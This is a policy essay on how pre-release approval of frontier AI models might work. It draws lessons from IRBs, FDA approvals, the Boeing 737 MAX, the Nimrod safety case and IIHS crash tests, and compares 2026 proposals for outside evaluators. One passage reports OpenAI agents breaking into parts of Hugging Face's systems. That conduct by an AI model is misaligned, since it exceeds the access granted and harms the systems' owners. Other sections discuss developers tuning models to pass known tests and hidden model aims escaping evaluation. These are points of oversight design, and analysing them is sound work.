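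Simon Whitney, a physician, puts more weight on patients who die waiting. One of his examples is ISIS-2, a trial of heart attack treatments published in 1988. According to Undark (2024), a science magazine, American hospitals gave patients a four-page consent form during emergency care. The United States had 20,000 eligible patients a month and enrolled an average of 12, while Britain, without a lengthy form, enrolled 180. Rory Collins, who helped lead the trial, concluded that the American consent process had caused about 10,000 unnecessary deaths by delaying the result. IFP cites a lower estimate of several thousand. Both figures depend on how much faster the trial would have finished and how soon doctors would have acted on the result. The two countries' hospitals also differed in other ways, which may explain part of the enrollment gap.

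The long form may not even have informed people better. Whitney cites an experiment by Lynn Epstein and Louis Lasagna in which people who read a short consent form understood the study better than those who read a long one, and were more likely to realise that the drug could be dangerous. If longer forms do inform people less, a board that adds a paragraph for completeness can leave patients less aware of the risk, which is a form of proxy compliance.

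According to Whitney, IRBs worked more efficiently before 1998, when a congressional inquiry followed a report that they were too overworked to protect people reliably. Between 1998 and 2002, according to IFP, the government suspended or restricted federally funded research at eight major hospitals and universities, including Duke and Johns Hopkins. Inspectors looked largely at whether boards had documented each step, because records were what they could check. Universities responded by hiring full-time compliance staff to make sure inspectors would find nothing missing from the records.

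Defenders of review boards argue that a researcher who wants a result, or a company that wants a product, shouldn't be the only judge of whether the risk to someone else is acceptable. Jesse Gelsinger died in 1999 in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania, and the lead investigator had a financial interest in a company that stood to gain from the trial. A later investigation found that Gelsinger had not been fully told about the known risks. Damages can't undo a death, and volunteers can't assess a protocol for themselves. These are good reasons to review a study before it starts. But a board had approved Gelsinger's trial, and IFP notes that insiders dominated the university's oversight, so the case supports independent review more than it supports the system in place at the time.

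A second argument is that review has most of its effect before researchers submit anything. An experienced medical researcher told Astral Codex Ten that no IRB had ever blocked one of their studies or required more than trivial changes. The researcher thought one possible reason was that the team always considered consent when designing a study. In Carpenter and Ting's model of drug approval, the threat of refusal similarly changes what companies submit. Counting refusals would therefore understate the benefit of review, because it would miss the plans that researchers drop or improve in advance. Refusals are also hard to count. Whitney, who calls the whole subject "a largely data-free zone", says there is no national record of rejected proposals and knows of no board that tracks how many it turned down as abusive.

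Boards also give people somewhere to complain. Workers who fill in surveys on Amazon's Mechanical Turk website told the same blog that academic researchers sometimes refused to pay them without good reason, and that Amazon would not intervene. Mentioning the researcher's IRB often settled the dispute. This benefit comes from having an authority with power over the researcher and doesn't require approval in advance.

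Schneider and Whitney are persuasive about surveys, questionnaires and studies of routine care, where the possible harm is small and the delay is certain, but less so about a trial like the one that killed Gelsinger. Hyman asked in 2007 whether IRBs are the "least worst" way to promote ethical research, and there is still not enough evidence to answer his question.

### What reforms have changed

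American regulators have tried to concentrate review on riskier studies. A revision of the main federal rules, which took full effect by 2020, exempted more kinds of low-risk research and ended yearly renewal for certain minimal-risk studies. This is the simplest answer to Schneider's complaint, but someone still has to decide which studies are exempt, and federal guidance says it should not be the investigator.

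A second reform replaced many local reviews with one. The National Institutes of Health has required a single IRB for the multi-site studies it funds since 2018, and in 2020 the health department extended the rule to most research it supports. In a trial of flu vaccines for patients with heart disease, sites that accepted the central board's review got approval in 81 days on average, compared with 121 at the others. They also reported higher costs and more administrative work at first, because the process was new. Some sites accepted the central review and then repeated parts of it themselves.

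These results concern speed. *A Scoping Review on Bioethics Challenges of Conducting Clinical Research* (April 2026) finds too little data to compare central and local review on quality, satisfaction or efficiency. The government is extending central review anyway. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) describes Operation TrialBlazer, which the health department announced in June 2026, as a programme to speed up American trials and make the country more competitive. The programme includes a single IRB for industry trials at several sites, which needs formal rulemaking that can take more than a year, according to BioCentury's *Tracking FDA’s TrialBlazer reforms* (2026).

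IFP wants to go further and let university researchers choose any qualified board, as drug companies already can. Independent boards handled 25 percent of research on investigational drugs in 2012 and 48 percent in 2021. IFP compared their fees with those of 44 universities and found that the independent boards charged similar amounts for first reviews but more for renewals. It argues that a board that sees hundreds of similar trials learns what goes wrong in them, and that an outside board doesn't answer to the university that employs the researcher.

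Researchers may choose the most lenient board. IFP argues that a careless board risks failing an audit and losing its reputation. But the FDA found that independent boards, which reviewed about half of the research it regulates, made up less than 5 percent of the boards it had selected for inspection. Its inspectors found serious violations in 7 percent of their inspections of independent boards, compared with 4 percent overall. The FDA now plans to inspect independent boards at least once every five years. An independent board approved the fictitious device. Arnold Ventures warns that private equity ownership of boards can create conflicts of interest.

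Many for-profit boards judge quality by measures such as accreditation based largely on policies and records, compliance with regulations, satisfied researchers and fast turnaround (Medical Xpress, 2020). None of these shows whether a board notices a dangerous plan. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts that boards competing for customers will put their effort into what those customers can see, because that earns them business. The American bills that would license private organisations to assess AI models could create the same kind of market, in which developers choose and pay their own reviewers.

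### A lighter review for AI research

IRBs review AI research only when it involves human subjects, and under federal rules they should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge a study produces. A project to build a better surveillance system could therefore pass if it treated its volunteers well. Boards also often lack members who understand AI. The Department of Veterans Affairs tried to address this by adding questions about AI to its IRB applications. *Informing the ethical review of human subjects research utilizing artificial intelligence* (Makridis, Boese and colleagues, 2023) reports that the questions sped up review and made it easier for reviewers to assess the risks. The study did not test whether reviewers caught more dangerous projects.

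Stanford University created a separate process for the effects that IRBs leave out. Bernstein and colleagues described its first year in *Ethics and Society Review* (2021). Researchers who applied for grants from the university's institute for human-centred AI had to write a short statement on how their project might harm society and what they would do about it. A panel from several disciplines read the statement, commented and sometimes asked for another round of review. The institute released the money only after the researchers completed the process.

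The panel reviewed 41 proposals. Of the researchers who answered a survey afterwards, 58 percent said the process had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to go through it again. They also wanted more guidance on how to think about ethical problems. These answers are encouraging, since few researchers speak so well of their IRB. But the respondents had just received money from the institute, and their saying that the review influenced a design doesn't show that it made the design safer. Nobody compared the projects with similar ones that skipped the review.

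Stanford's review places little burden on researchers because they submit only one statement, while they can still change their plans. It has no required tests or passing score. This suits grant proposals, where any harm is distant and the project may never produce anything. A reviewer of a finished frontier model would need evidence of what the model can do, and the developer would already have spent heavily on it.

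### How far the comparison holds

Like IRBs, reviewers of frontier models would decide in advance whether something risky may go ahead, but the two differ in several ways that affect the compliance burden.

| | IRB | Review of a frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| What the reviewer judges | A plan on paper | A finished model that the reviewer can test |
| Who might be harmed | Volunteers who sign a consent form | Anyone, including people who never use the model |
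| Who seeks approval | Thousands of researchers, many with little money | A few very rich companies |
| Who reviews | About 2,300 boards | Probably one or a few bodies per country |

Most of the evidence on burden comes from small studies, so it transfers poorly to large AI companies. Whitney himself reports that a friend who helps develop gene therapies with large drug companies finds that IRBs aren't really a problem, because her organisation has standard procedures that its boards accept. Someone like Alexander, with an unpaid project and no staff, gives up. The comparison is therefore a better guide to how approval would affect a university group or a start-up than to how it would affect OpenAI. Even at a rich company, though, the hours spent on approval come from a small number of experts, as they did when pathogen licensing made protective research more expensive.

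Inconsistency between boards should also be a smaller problem, because a single national reviewer would not reach 43 different decisions about one model. But several governments with separate approval rules could recreate the problem. A safety team might then have to run similar tests in a different format for each country, which is the one kind of burden Silberman and Kahn were confident about.

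AI reviewers have an advantage over IRBs because they can test the product. An IRB can only read a plan and imagine what might go wrong, whereas CAISI found flaws in ChatGPT Agent by attacking it. The reviewers in Roche's case could not have tested hexamethonium themselves. A reviewer of AI models who relied on the developer's documents would give up this advantage, and would probably drift towards correcting the documents, as did the panels that Lidz and colleagues watched.

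Other differences make AI review harder. A volunteer can decline to join a study or withdraw from it, but the public can't opt out of the risks from a dangerous model. The harm from one bad study is also limited to the people in it, so society can tolerate an occasional false approval by an IRB. These differences strengthen the case for checking models before deployment, and they make a check that creates false confidence more harmful.

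The effect of review would be even harder to measure for AI models than for research on human subjects. Suppose, with invented numbers, that companies release ten frontier models a year and one in fifty would cause a serious accident without review. A review that prevented half of these accidents would reduce the total over ten years from two to one, and nobody could tell whether the difference was due to the review or to luck. A reviewer of AI models would need other ways to learn whether its work was useful, such as recording how much of the developer's staff time each request took and what it changed in the model. It could also submit a model with a hidden flaw to see whether its own testers find it, much as GAO tested review boards with the imaginary device.

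## What drug, aircraft and military safety approvals show

Nobody knows how much harm institutional review boards (IRBs) prevent. Regulators of drugs and aircraft have better evidence because they can observe whether a drug lengthens patients' lives and whether a bad design makes an aircraft crash. These outcomes can show that a reviewer relied on a poor test, though sometimes only years after approval.

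### Testing before and after sale

Drug companies agree their test plans with the FDA and run more tests on riskier or more novel products, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023). The report recommends a similar approval step for AI models. Drug companies would run some trials even without the approval requirement, if only to persuade doctors to prescribe their drugs. A faster route to market, which the FDA opened in 1992, gives some idea of how much testing depends on the agency's power to refuse approval.

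Under accelerated approval, a company can sell a drug for a serious condition on early evidence that it is likely to help. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to find out whether it does. Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025) report in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* that nearly half of the accelerated approvals from 1992 to 2020 had no completed confirmatory trial. Some of those approvals were too recent for a trial to have finished, but companies' trials were also often late.

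A company that needs a trial result before it can sell a drug has a strong reason to finish the trial. Once the drug is on sale, the company earns money while the trial is unfinished, and a bad result could end the sales. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* found that companies finished confirmatory trials sooner if they had started them before accelerated approval. Companies with better drugs may also start earlier, so the timing may not explain the whole difference.

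An AI developer that promises to test a model after release has the same reason to delay the tests. When a company would rather not run a test, a regulator's power to block release until it has reviewed the results is probably much more effective than a promise.

### What waiting costs patients

Opponents of approval point to the people who die waiting for good drugs to be approved. The Out of Control blog post *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* responds to White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett's suggestion that advanced AI models be released only once "proven safe", like drugs. Its main example is the beta blocker propranolol, which the FDA approved in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe. By the post's account, the FDA took until 1978 to approve it for high blood pressure and angina. The post attributes thousands of deaths a year to such delays but gives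 no source, and Carpenter and Ting found no rigorous method behind a similar figure.

Naci and colleagues have a firmer estimate for cancer drugs, measuring the years of life older Americans gained because the FDA let these drugs onto the market before the confirmatory trials were complete. About 179,000 people on Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, received a drug in this early period between 2012 and 2020. By the end of 2022, they had gained an estimated 76,164 years of life, an average of about five months each.

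Three approvals, for melanoma and lung cancer, accounted for 68 percent of the gain. More than half of the patients took a drug for a use with no demonstrated effect on survival, and 17 percent took one for a use that later lost its approval. Medicare spent an extra $20.1 billion. If the FDA had made every company wait, some patients with melanoma or lung cancer would have died sooner, while many others would have avoided an expensive treatment that did not lengthen their lives.

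The estimate probably overstates the harm from waiting. It assumes that the trials would have taken as long if the companies had been unable to sell the drugs in the meantime. When a prescription could have been for several uses, the researchers also assigned it to a use that lengthened lives, if there was one.

Delay can prevent harm too. In 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, and an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept asking for more data, partly because she suspected that the drug damaged nerves. While the company was still answering her questions, doctors in Germany and Australia linked the drug to birth defects. The company withdrew its application in 1962. The wait protected American families because evidence was arriving from countries where patients were already taking the drug. If nobody is using or testing an AI model during a waiting period, the reviewer will learn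 nothing about it from the wait.

Out of Control's post also argues that AI moves too fast for approval, since a drug typically takes 10 to 15 years to develop and a model often lasts only 10 to 15 months. The comparison is misleading because the drug figure covers everything from discovery to registration. The FDA's own decision on a standard drug took about a year by the early 2000s. Still, a three-month wait would take up 20 to 30 percent of a model's time on the market. Users would lose less than that figure suggests because they could keep using the previous model, whereas some cancer patients waiting for a new drug have no alternative.

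### Tumour shrinkage in place of survival

Accelerated approval relies on proxies called surrogate measures. One is the response rate, the share of patients whose tumours shrink. Another is progression-free survival, how long patients live without their cancer getting worse.

*Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) examined 46 accelerated approvals for cancer from 2013 to 2017, for which companies had had more than five years to run confirmatory trials. The trials showed longer survival or better quality of life in 20 cases and no such benefit in 19, so the surrogate measure had been right in about half the cases with results. Results for the other 7 were not yet available.

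Some of the 19 drugs without a demonstrated benefit might still show one in a larger or longer trial, as AACR's *Fewer Than Half of Accelerated Approval Drugs Showed Clinical Benefit* (2024) notes. The count of 20 drugs with a demonstrated benefit could also be too high, because a gain can be statistically significant but too small for patients to notice.

Even so, the FDA converted 29 of the 46 to regular approval, so at least nine got it without a demonstrated benefit. Liu and colleagues also examined all 48 conversions of cancer drugs approved between 2013 and 2023. Only 19 relied on evidence of longer survival. Most of the others relied on surrogate measures again, although confirmatory trials are meant to check whether the first surrogate was right. In one case the FDA converted the approval despite a negative confirmatory trial. Cliff told AACR that the FDA gives up significant leverage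 once it converts an approval, because it becomes harder to get further trials finished or to withdraw the drug.

The FDA has become faster at withdrawing mistaken accelerated approvals. The time from approval to withdrawal fell from 9.9 years to 3.6 over the period studied.

AI evaluations are surrogate measures too. A model's score on questions about viruses, for example, stands in for the help it would give someone building a biological weapon. Cancer researchers can compare tumour shrinkage with survival across many trials, but nobody can run a trial that checks an AI benchmark against a real catastrophe. Even Anthropic's laboratory trial of the biological risk had ambiguous results. The Ada Lovelace Institute adds that the FDA mostly judges products in narrow contexts, while a general-purpose model can do things that nobody thought to test. If established cancer measures are right only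 half the time in hard cases, a reviewer should not expect much more from a new AI benchmark.

### How the 737 MAX won approval

An airline cannot fly a new type of aircraft until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) finds that the design meets its safety standards. The FAA has too few engineers to check everything itself, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to make findings on its behalf. The company still pays these employees, but they are meant to represent the government. Regulators in other countries do the same, because the manufacturer's engineers know the product best. In 2018 four American manufacturers approved about 94 percent of the certification activities for their own aircraft, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

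This delegation was meant for familiar, low-risk designs, so that the FAA's engineers could study new or dangerous ones. On the 737 MAX, the FAA delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks to Boeing in 2013. By November 2016, four months before it approved the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91.

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which made it less stable in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilot. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. In October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS more than 20 times on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and the pilots lost control. An Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in much the same way in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 passengers and crew.

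Boeing employees had noticed the danger years earlier. In a simulator in 2012, a company test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and called the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes pilots will respond within four seconds. At least four of the employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told the agency, and no rule required Boeing to. In 2015 one of these employees asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to a single faulty sensor. Boeing did not change the design in response, or after a 2016 test flight prompted another concern about faulty readings.

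Boeing's staff discovered the hazard, but the reviewer never learned enough to act on it. Pressure on the authorised employees may be part of the reason. In a November 2016 company survey, 39 percent of respondents said they had felt "undue pressure", and 29 percent worried about what would happen if they reported it.

The approval process gave Boeing a reason to play down MCAS. According to minutes of a 2013 meeting, there might be "a greater certification and training impact" if Boeing emphasised MCAS as a new function. Staff planned to describe it as an addition to an existing system, and a Boeing employee authorised to represent the FAA agreed. Boeing had also promised Southwest Airlines, which had 200 MAX aircraft on firm order, a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving to the MAX.

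In March 2016 Boeing's managers approved a more powerful version of MCAS. Within hours, the company asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not learn about the redesign until after the Lion Air crash. Boeing did not repeat its failure analysis for the redesigned system.

If only new models needed a full review, AI developers would also be tempted to describe a new model as an update to an existing one. A reviewer who relied on the developer's description might not look closely at the one change that mattered.

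The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report with hindsight and were highly critical of both Boeing and the FAA, but much of their case rests on Boeing's emails and presentations from before the crashes. None of this evidence shows that certification paperwork left Boeing's engineers too busy to look for flaws. Boeing cut 2,000 hours of work from one set of electronics tests, but it did so to save money. The MAX is therefore strong evidence of proxy compliance and concealment, but much weaker evidence that approval displaces the search for hazards.

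### Reforms, and aviation's safety record

In December 2020, Congress passed a law that overhauled aircraft certification. It requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of systems that move flight controls without a pilot's command. The FAA said in 2022 that Boeing's authorised staff must be able to "act without interference by company officials", according to Fidelity's *FAA must address concerns before extending Boeing regulatory program, senator says*.

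Boeing's problems continued after the changes. In January 2024 a panel blew off a MAX in flight because of an assembly mistake, and the FAA limited Boeing to producing 38 MAXs a month. Five months before the accident, FAA officials had asked their superiors to let Boeing resume issuing final safety certificates for finished aircraft, according to the Senate Commerce Committee.

From September 2025, FAA inspectors and Boeing's authorised staff took turns, week by week, to certify some of the company's finished aircraft. Over eight months, the FAA saw comparable findings about production quality from both groups, and in July 2026 it let Boeing certify all of its finished 737 MAX and 787 aircraft again (FAA, 2026). This is good evidence that company staff can handle a well-understood check, but little evidence about whether they would report a flaw in a new design. Only that second, harder task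 matters for AI models, because every copy of a model is identical and each update changes the design.

American airlines had one passenger death from 2010 to 2018, while the country had more than ten million commercial flights a year. Both MAX crashes happened to foreign airlines, so that figure excludes them. Many things besides design approval contributed to the record, including pilot training, maintenance and accident investigation. The committee thinks this success made Boeing and the FAA complacent, and led people to treat compliance as if it were safety.

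Aviation also learns from mistakes before they kill anyone, through confidential incident reports that NASA has collected from pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics since 1976. NASA doesn't regulate airlines, and it removes names before sharing what it learns. Someone who reports an accidental violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or licence suspension, unless the case involves a crime or an accident. California and New York instead require large developers to report AI incidents and penalise those that don't.

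The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew had the same problem in the same aircraft. A third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit told them to flip two switches that cut power to the tail control that MCAS was moving. The crew landed safely. The captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention the switches, so the next crew did not know what had worked. A fuller report might have saved 189 people, even though certification had already failed.

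AI companies could learn from near misses as airlines do, and more quickly, because millions of people may use the same model within days. But aviation's system developed in response to accidents that each killed at most a few hundred people. Reporting incidents would not replace a check before release if a single AI failure could do far more damage.

### The Nimrod's safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked onto a very hot pipe in a part of the fuselage that had no fire suppression system and that the crew could not reach. The aircraft had an approved safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

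The Nimrod safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. *The Nimrod Review* (UK government, 2009), the official inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, found that it missed the danger entirely. He judged that people working with proper skill and care would have identified the fire risk and prevented the accident. Hindsight makes that judgement easier, but the design placed fuel close to pipes at about 400 degrees, and the fleet had a history of leaks.

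In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) described how the process had failed. The Ministry of Defence had left the whole safety case to the aircraft's manufacturers. The crews and engineers at the Nimrod's home base took no part in it, and few knew it existed. Officials signed off the safety case during a PowerPoint presentation, although 40 percent of the risks remained open or poorly controlled, including the one that destroyed the aircraft.

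Most of the people involved in the Nimrod's safety case already believed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. The Haddon-Cave review called their work a "tick-box" exercise, as quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. Haddon-Cave also found that military safety cases in general were long and hard to read, and gave minor hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. Auditors checked that people had followed the process but rarely asked whether the argument was right. A public inquiry into a British rail crash had heard similar complaints a few years earlier.

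One of the main faults of the Nimrod aircraft's safety case was that the people who knew most about the dangers spent almost no time on it. The usual worry about compliance is that it takes up these people's time. An AI company trying to avoid this could repeat the Nimrod mistake by having consultants or AI agents write its risk reports so that its red team can keep working. The reports might then leave out what only the red team knows. Anthropic's staff found their weakest protections while writing a safeguards report themselves.

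Haddon-Cave wanted to keep the safety case because he thought it gave people a valuable structure for anticipating risks, if they used it to think. He wanted the armed forces and their regulator to write it, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. He thought it should be short, easy to understand and in proportion to the risk. He also proposed calling it a "Risk Case", since people who set out to show that an aircraft is safe tend to collect evidence that it is instead of looking for risks.

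Those changes have proved hard to sustain, at least outside the armed forces. Sixteen years after Haddon-Cave's review, the British nuclear industry had the same problem. In November 2025 the UK government's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* recommended that nuclear companies go back to using safety cases themselves, so that the cases would not be "a paper exercise for regulatory approval".

The Nimrod is a single case, and an unusually bad one. Investigators examine the safety cases of aircraft that crash, and nobody has counted the accidents that other safety cases prevented. The Nimrod was also an old aircraft already in service, and its 30-year record encouraged complacency. A new AI model would have no such record, but the people writing its safety case would be under pressure to meet a launch date.

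### Cars that protected the driver

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, rates cars by crashing them. It cannot block a car from sale, but manufacturers want its awards. In 2012 it introduced a test in which a quarter of the car's width, on the driver's side, hits a barrier at 40 miles an hour. Thirteen manufacturers responded quickly by changing the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of these then earned the top rating, "good".

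To find out whether passengers had benefited too, IIHS researchers ran the same test on the passenger side of seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings (*Small overlap gap*, 2016).

| Passenger-side result | Vehicles |
|---|---|
| Good | 1 |
| Acceptable | 3 |
| Marginal | 2 |
| Poor | 1 |

In the worst vehicle, the 2015 Toyota RAV4, the barrier pushed the structure 13 inches further into the cabin on the passenger side than on the driver's. The RAV4 and one other vehicle looked different on the two sides once engineers removed the bumper covers. Two more had much weaker structures on the passenger side but looked the same on both sides, so an inspector who only looked at them would have missed the difference.

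Manufacturers had improved the driver's side, which the institute tested, and in several vehicles had done much less for the passenger side. The institute did not accuse them of cheating. The passenger seat is often empty, and the institute had encouraged companies to fix the driver's side first if that was faster. The study also did not show that passengers had become less safe than before.

The researchers also ran an older test, with a wider overlap, on the passenger side of two of the vehicles, including the RAV4, and both did well. Other countries also run that test, including some where the driver sits on the right, so manufacturers that sell the same model around the world have to protect both sides. Only IIHS ran the newer test, so manufacturers had no such reason to pass it on both sides. Different tests in different countries add to the compliance burden, but they also make it harder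 for a company to prepare for only one test.

The institute began rating the passenger side in 2017 and made a good or acceptable result a condition of its highest award for 2018. In April 2018, five of seven small SUVs earned a good passenger-side rating, according to FenderBender's *IIHS Rates Five Small SUVs Good* (2018). This is a large improvement, though not an exact before-and-after comparison, because the groups contained different vehicles. The Ford Escape rated poor. An engineer at the institute said in The Truth About Cars' *Latest IIHS Crash Tests* (2018) that Ford had reinforced only the Escape's driver's side for the 2017 model year.

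Something similar could happen with an AI model if its developer trained it to refuse the kinds of dangerous request that a reviewer tests but did little about other kinds. A reviewer could check for this by testing a related danger without notice, as the institute did in 2016. This should work better for AI models than for cars, because a developer can often strengthen a filter in weeks, while a car manufacturer may have to wait for a new model year.

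### How soon mistakes show

IIHS found the passenger-side problem in laboratory tests, but the Nimrod aircraft's problem was discovered only after a fatal fire. Frontier models fall between these two cases, with some dangers easier to find in testing than others.

| Regime | How soon outcomes are known | Who does the testing | Can companies predict the tests? | How errors are corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
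| Ordinary drug approval | During trials for common effects; years later for rare ones | The company, under a plan agreed with the FDA | Yes | More trials, new labels, withdrawal |
| Accelerated approval of cancer drugs | Often more than five years after approval | The company | Yes | Confirmatory trials, withdrawal |
| Aircraft certification | Months or years after entry into service | Mostly the manufacturer, whose own staff approve much of the work | Largely | Incident reports, investigations, grounding |
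| The Nimrod's safety case | After an accident | The manufacturers, on paper | Largely | A public inquiry |
| IIHS crash tests | Immediately, in the test | IIHS | Yes, until it adds a test | New tests and ratings |
| Frontier models | Immediately for some jailbreaks; perhaps never for hidden aims | Mostly the developer, with some outside testers | Partly | New safeguards or withdrawal, unless anyone can download the model |

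## Ways to design approval so that the search for hazards continues

Legislators who want a check on frontier models before release must decide who runs the tests, how long the tests may take and what happens to a company that reports a problem. These choices affect how much time a safety team has to look for dangers that nobody has listed. AI companies and think tanks published several detailed proposals in 2026, which call for outside testing but differ on what should follow from the results.

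### Four proposals from 2026

In its June Advanced AI Framework, Anthropic (2026) proposes rules for developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These developers would test their models for risks from biological weapons, hacking, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other risks worse. They would publish a risk report every six months, and a summary called a system card when they released a model that was materially more capable than their earlier ones or had materially weaker safeguards. An outside evaluator would read the unredacted report, examine the models and publish a review.

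Anthropic's framework presents a government veto only as an option. An agency could forbid further releases if a developer had not published its reports, if the evaluator was unqualified or had too little time or access, or if the developer or evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe. Anthropic suggests limits on this power, such as making the agency go to court first. Because the risk reports are due on a regular schedule, a safety team could write much of them when no launch is near. But a team that reported a significant risk would give the agency grounds to block the company's models, which could recreate the pressure Karnofsky felt under Anthropic's old policy.

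In October Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had shown to members of Congress. The bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) argued that this could make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's head of federal affairs as saying that the draft left out some of what the company wanted. The company then promised changes, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

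OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would require the most capable models to undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release, once CAISI has the staff and equipment. It sets no numerical threshold for which models qualify. CAISI would test a model's capabilities and safeguards and recommend changes, but the developer would decide whether to release the model and would publish the findings with its response. Khan (2026), in a commentary of the same name for the Institute for Security and Technology, likens this arrangement to a government red team with a disclosure requirement.

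The think tank Third Way proposed a real veto in August. In its memo *Check Before Launch*, Sexton (2026) argues that an independent evaluation should determine whether each frontier model is safe to release, and that models that fail should stay off the market. He denies wanting a "standing veto", but his proposal meets Carpenter and Ezell's definition of approval regulation. The memo doesn't specify any tests, so nobody can estimate how much work the proposal would create for a safety team.

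Anthropic's chief executive went further than his company's framework in November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) sets out a plan that combines risk assessments, testing, embedded evaluators and limits on the speed of AI development. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that developers would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally. The government could block training and internal use as well as releases. The plan would cover dangers that arise before a launch, such as the OpenAI agents that broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems, but it would also give safety teams more assessments to write.

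| Proposal | Who is covered | Main work for the safety team | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's framework (June) | Developers above set levels of computing and of revenue or research spending | Tests for four dangers, six-monthly risk reports, system cards, answers to an evaluator | Optional, after specified violations |
| OpenAI's blueprint (June) | The most capable models | Support for CAISI's tests, a published response, yearly audits | None |
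| Third Way's vetting plan (August), by Sexton | Developers of frontier models, defined by training volume and capability | Support for an evaluation before release and further checks afterwards | Yes |
| Amodei's plan (November) | Frontier developers | Risk assessments before training and internal use, support for outside testers and embedded evaluators | Yes, including training and internal use |

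### Choosing the evaluator

A developer that chooses its own evaluator can look for one that asks for little. Anthropic's framework suggests that government agencies rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their public reasoning, then randomly assign highly rated ones to developers, especially when the stakes are high. The draft bill would reportedly let developers pay their evaluators if the payment didn't depend on the results, but evaluators might still be lenient in the hope of being hired again.

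In 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues published a test of a similar reform in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and re-measured some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited cut their pollution. The researchers made several changes at once, so the result doesn't show how much random assignment achieved by itself. Re-measuring pollution is also much easier than checking a judgement about a model's hidden aims.

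A new evaluator has to learn how a company's models and safeguards work, and the safety team has to explain them. Frequent reassignment would therefore use up the time that approval is supposed to protect. Assigning an evaluator for two or three years would save some of that time, but it would also give the evaluator longer to grow close to the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) recommends standard contract terms, disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors.

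Khan questions whether private evaluators are necessary. Governments often license private assessors when they have too many products to check, but there are only about five frontier developers. Government testers would not depend on fees from the companies and could use classified information more easily. But the government would have to hire most of them from those same companies, which pay more. CAISI's budget was $15 million when Sexton wrote, and he wants at least $100 million a year for it.

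### Evaluators inside the company

An evaluator who works inside a company can read what its staff have already written, so the safety team doesn't have to rewrite it for a regulator. The evaluator can also see whether anyone is searching for unlisted hazards.

Anthropic gives six METR staff employee-like access, according to *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026). It can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

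Redactions can matter a great deal, as they did in METR's October assessment of Anthropic's research. A regulator could read the unredacted version in confidence, as Anthropic's framework allows the outside evaluator to read a company's full risk report. The public would still have to trust the regulator, but the company would no longer control what the regulator saw.

The companies agreed to this access voluntarily, and Amodei wants the law to require it of every frontier developer. Candour would be the hardest thing to preserve under a mandatory scheme. Engineers may discuss a half-understood problem more readily with a visiting researcher than with someone whose report could stop the launch. A law could let embedded evaluators raise ordinary flaws with the company first and take only serious ones straight to the regulator. But it would have to define "serious" carefully, because Boeing's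 authorised staff kept a hazard to themselves under a system that relied on their judgement.

### Lists, surprise tests and free search

With a fixed list of tests, a safety team knows what to prepare and can spread the work over months, but the company can also train its model to pass. A reviewer could instead publish the list of dangers and keep the tests secret, much as the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety surprised car makers by testing the passenger side. Brundage and colleagues similarly want auditors to choose their own methods instead of checking the ones a company prefers.

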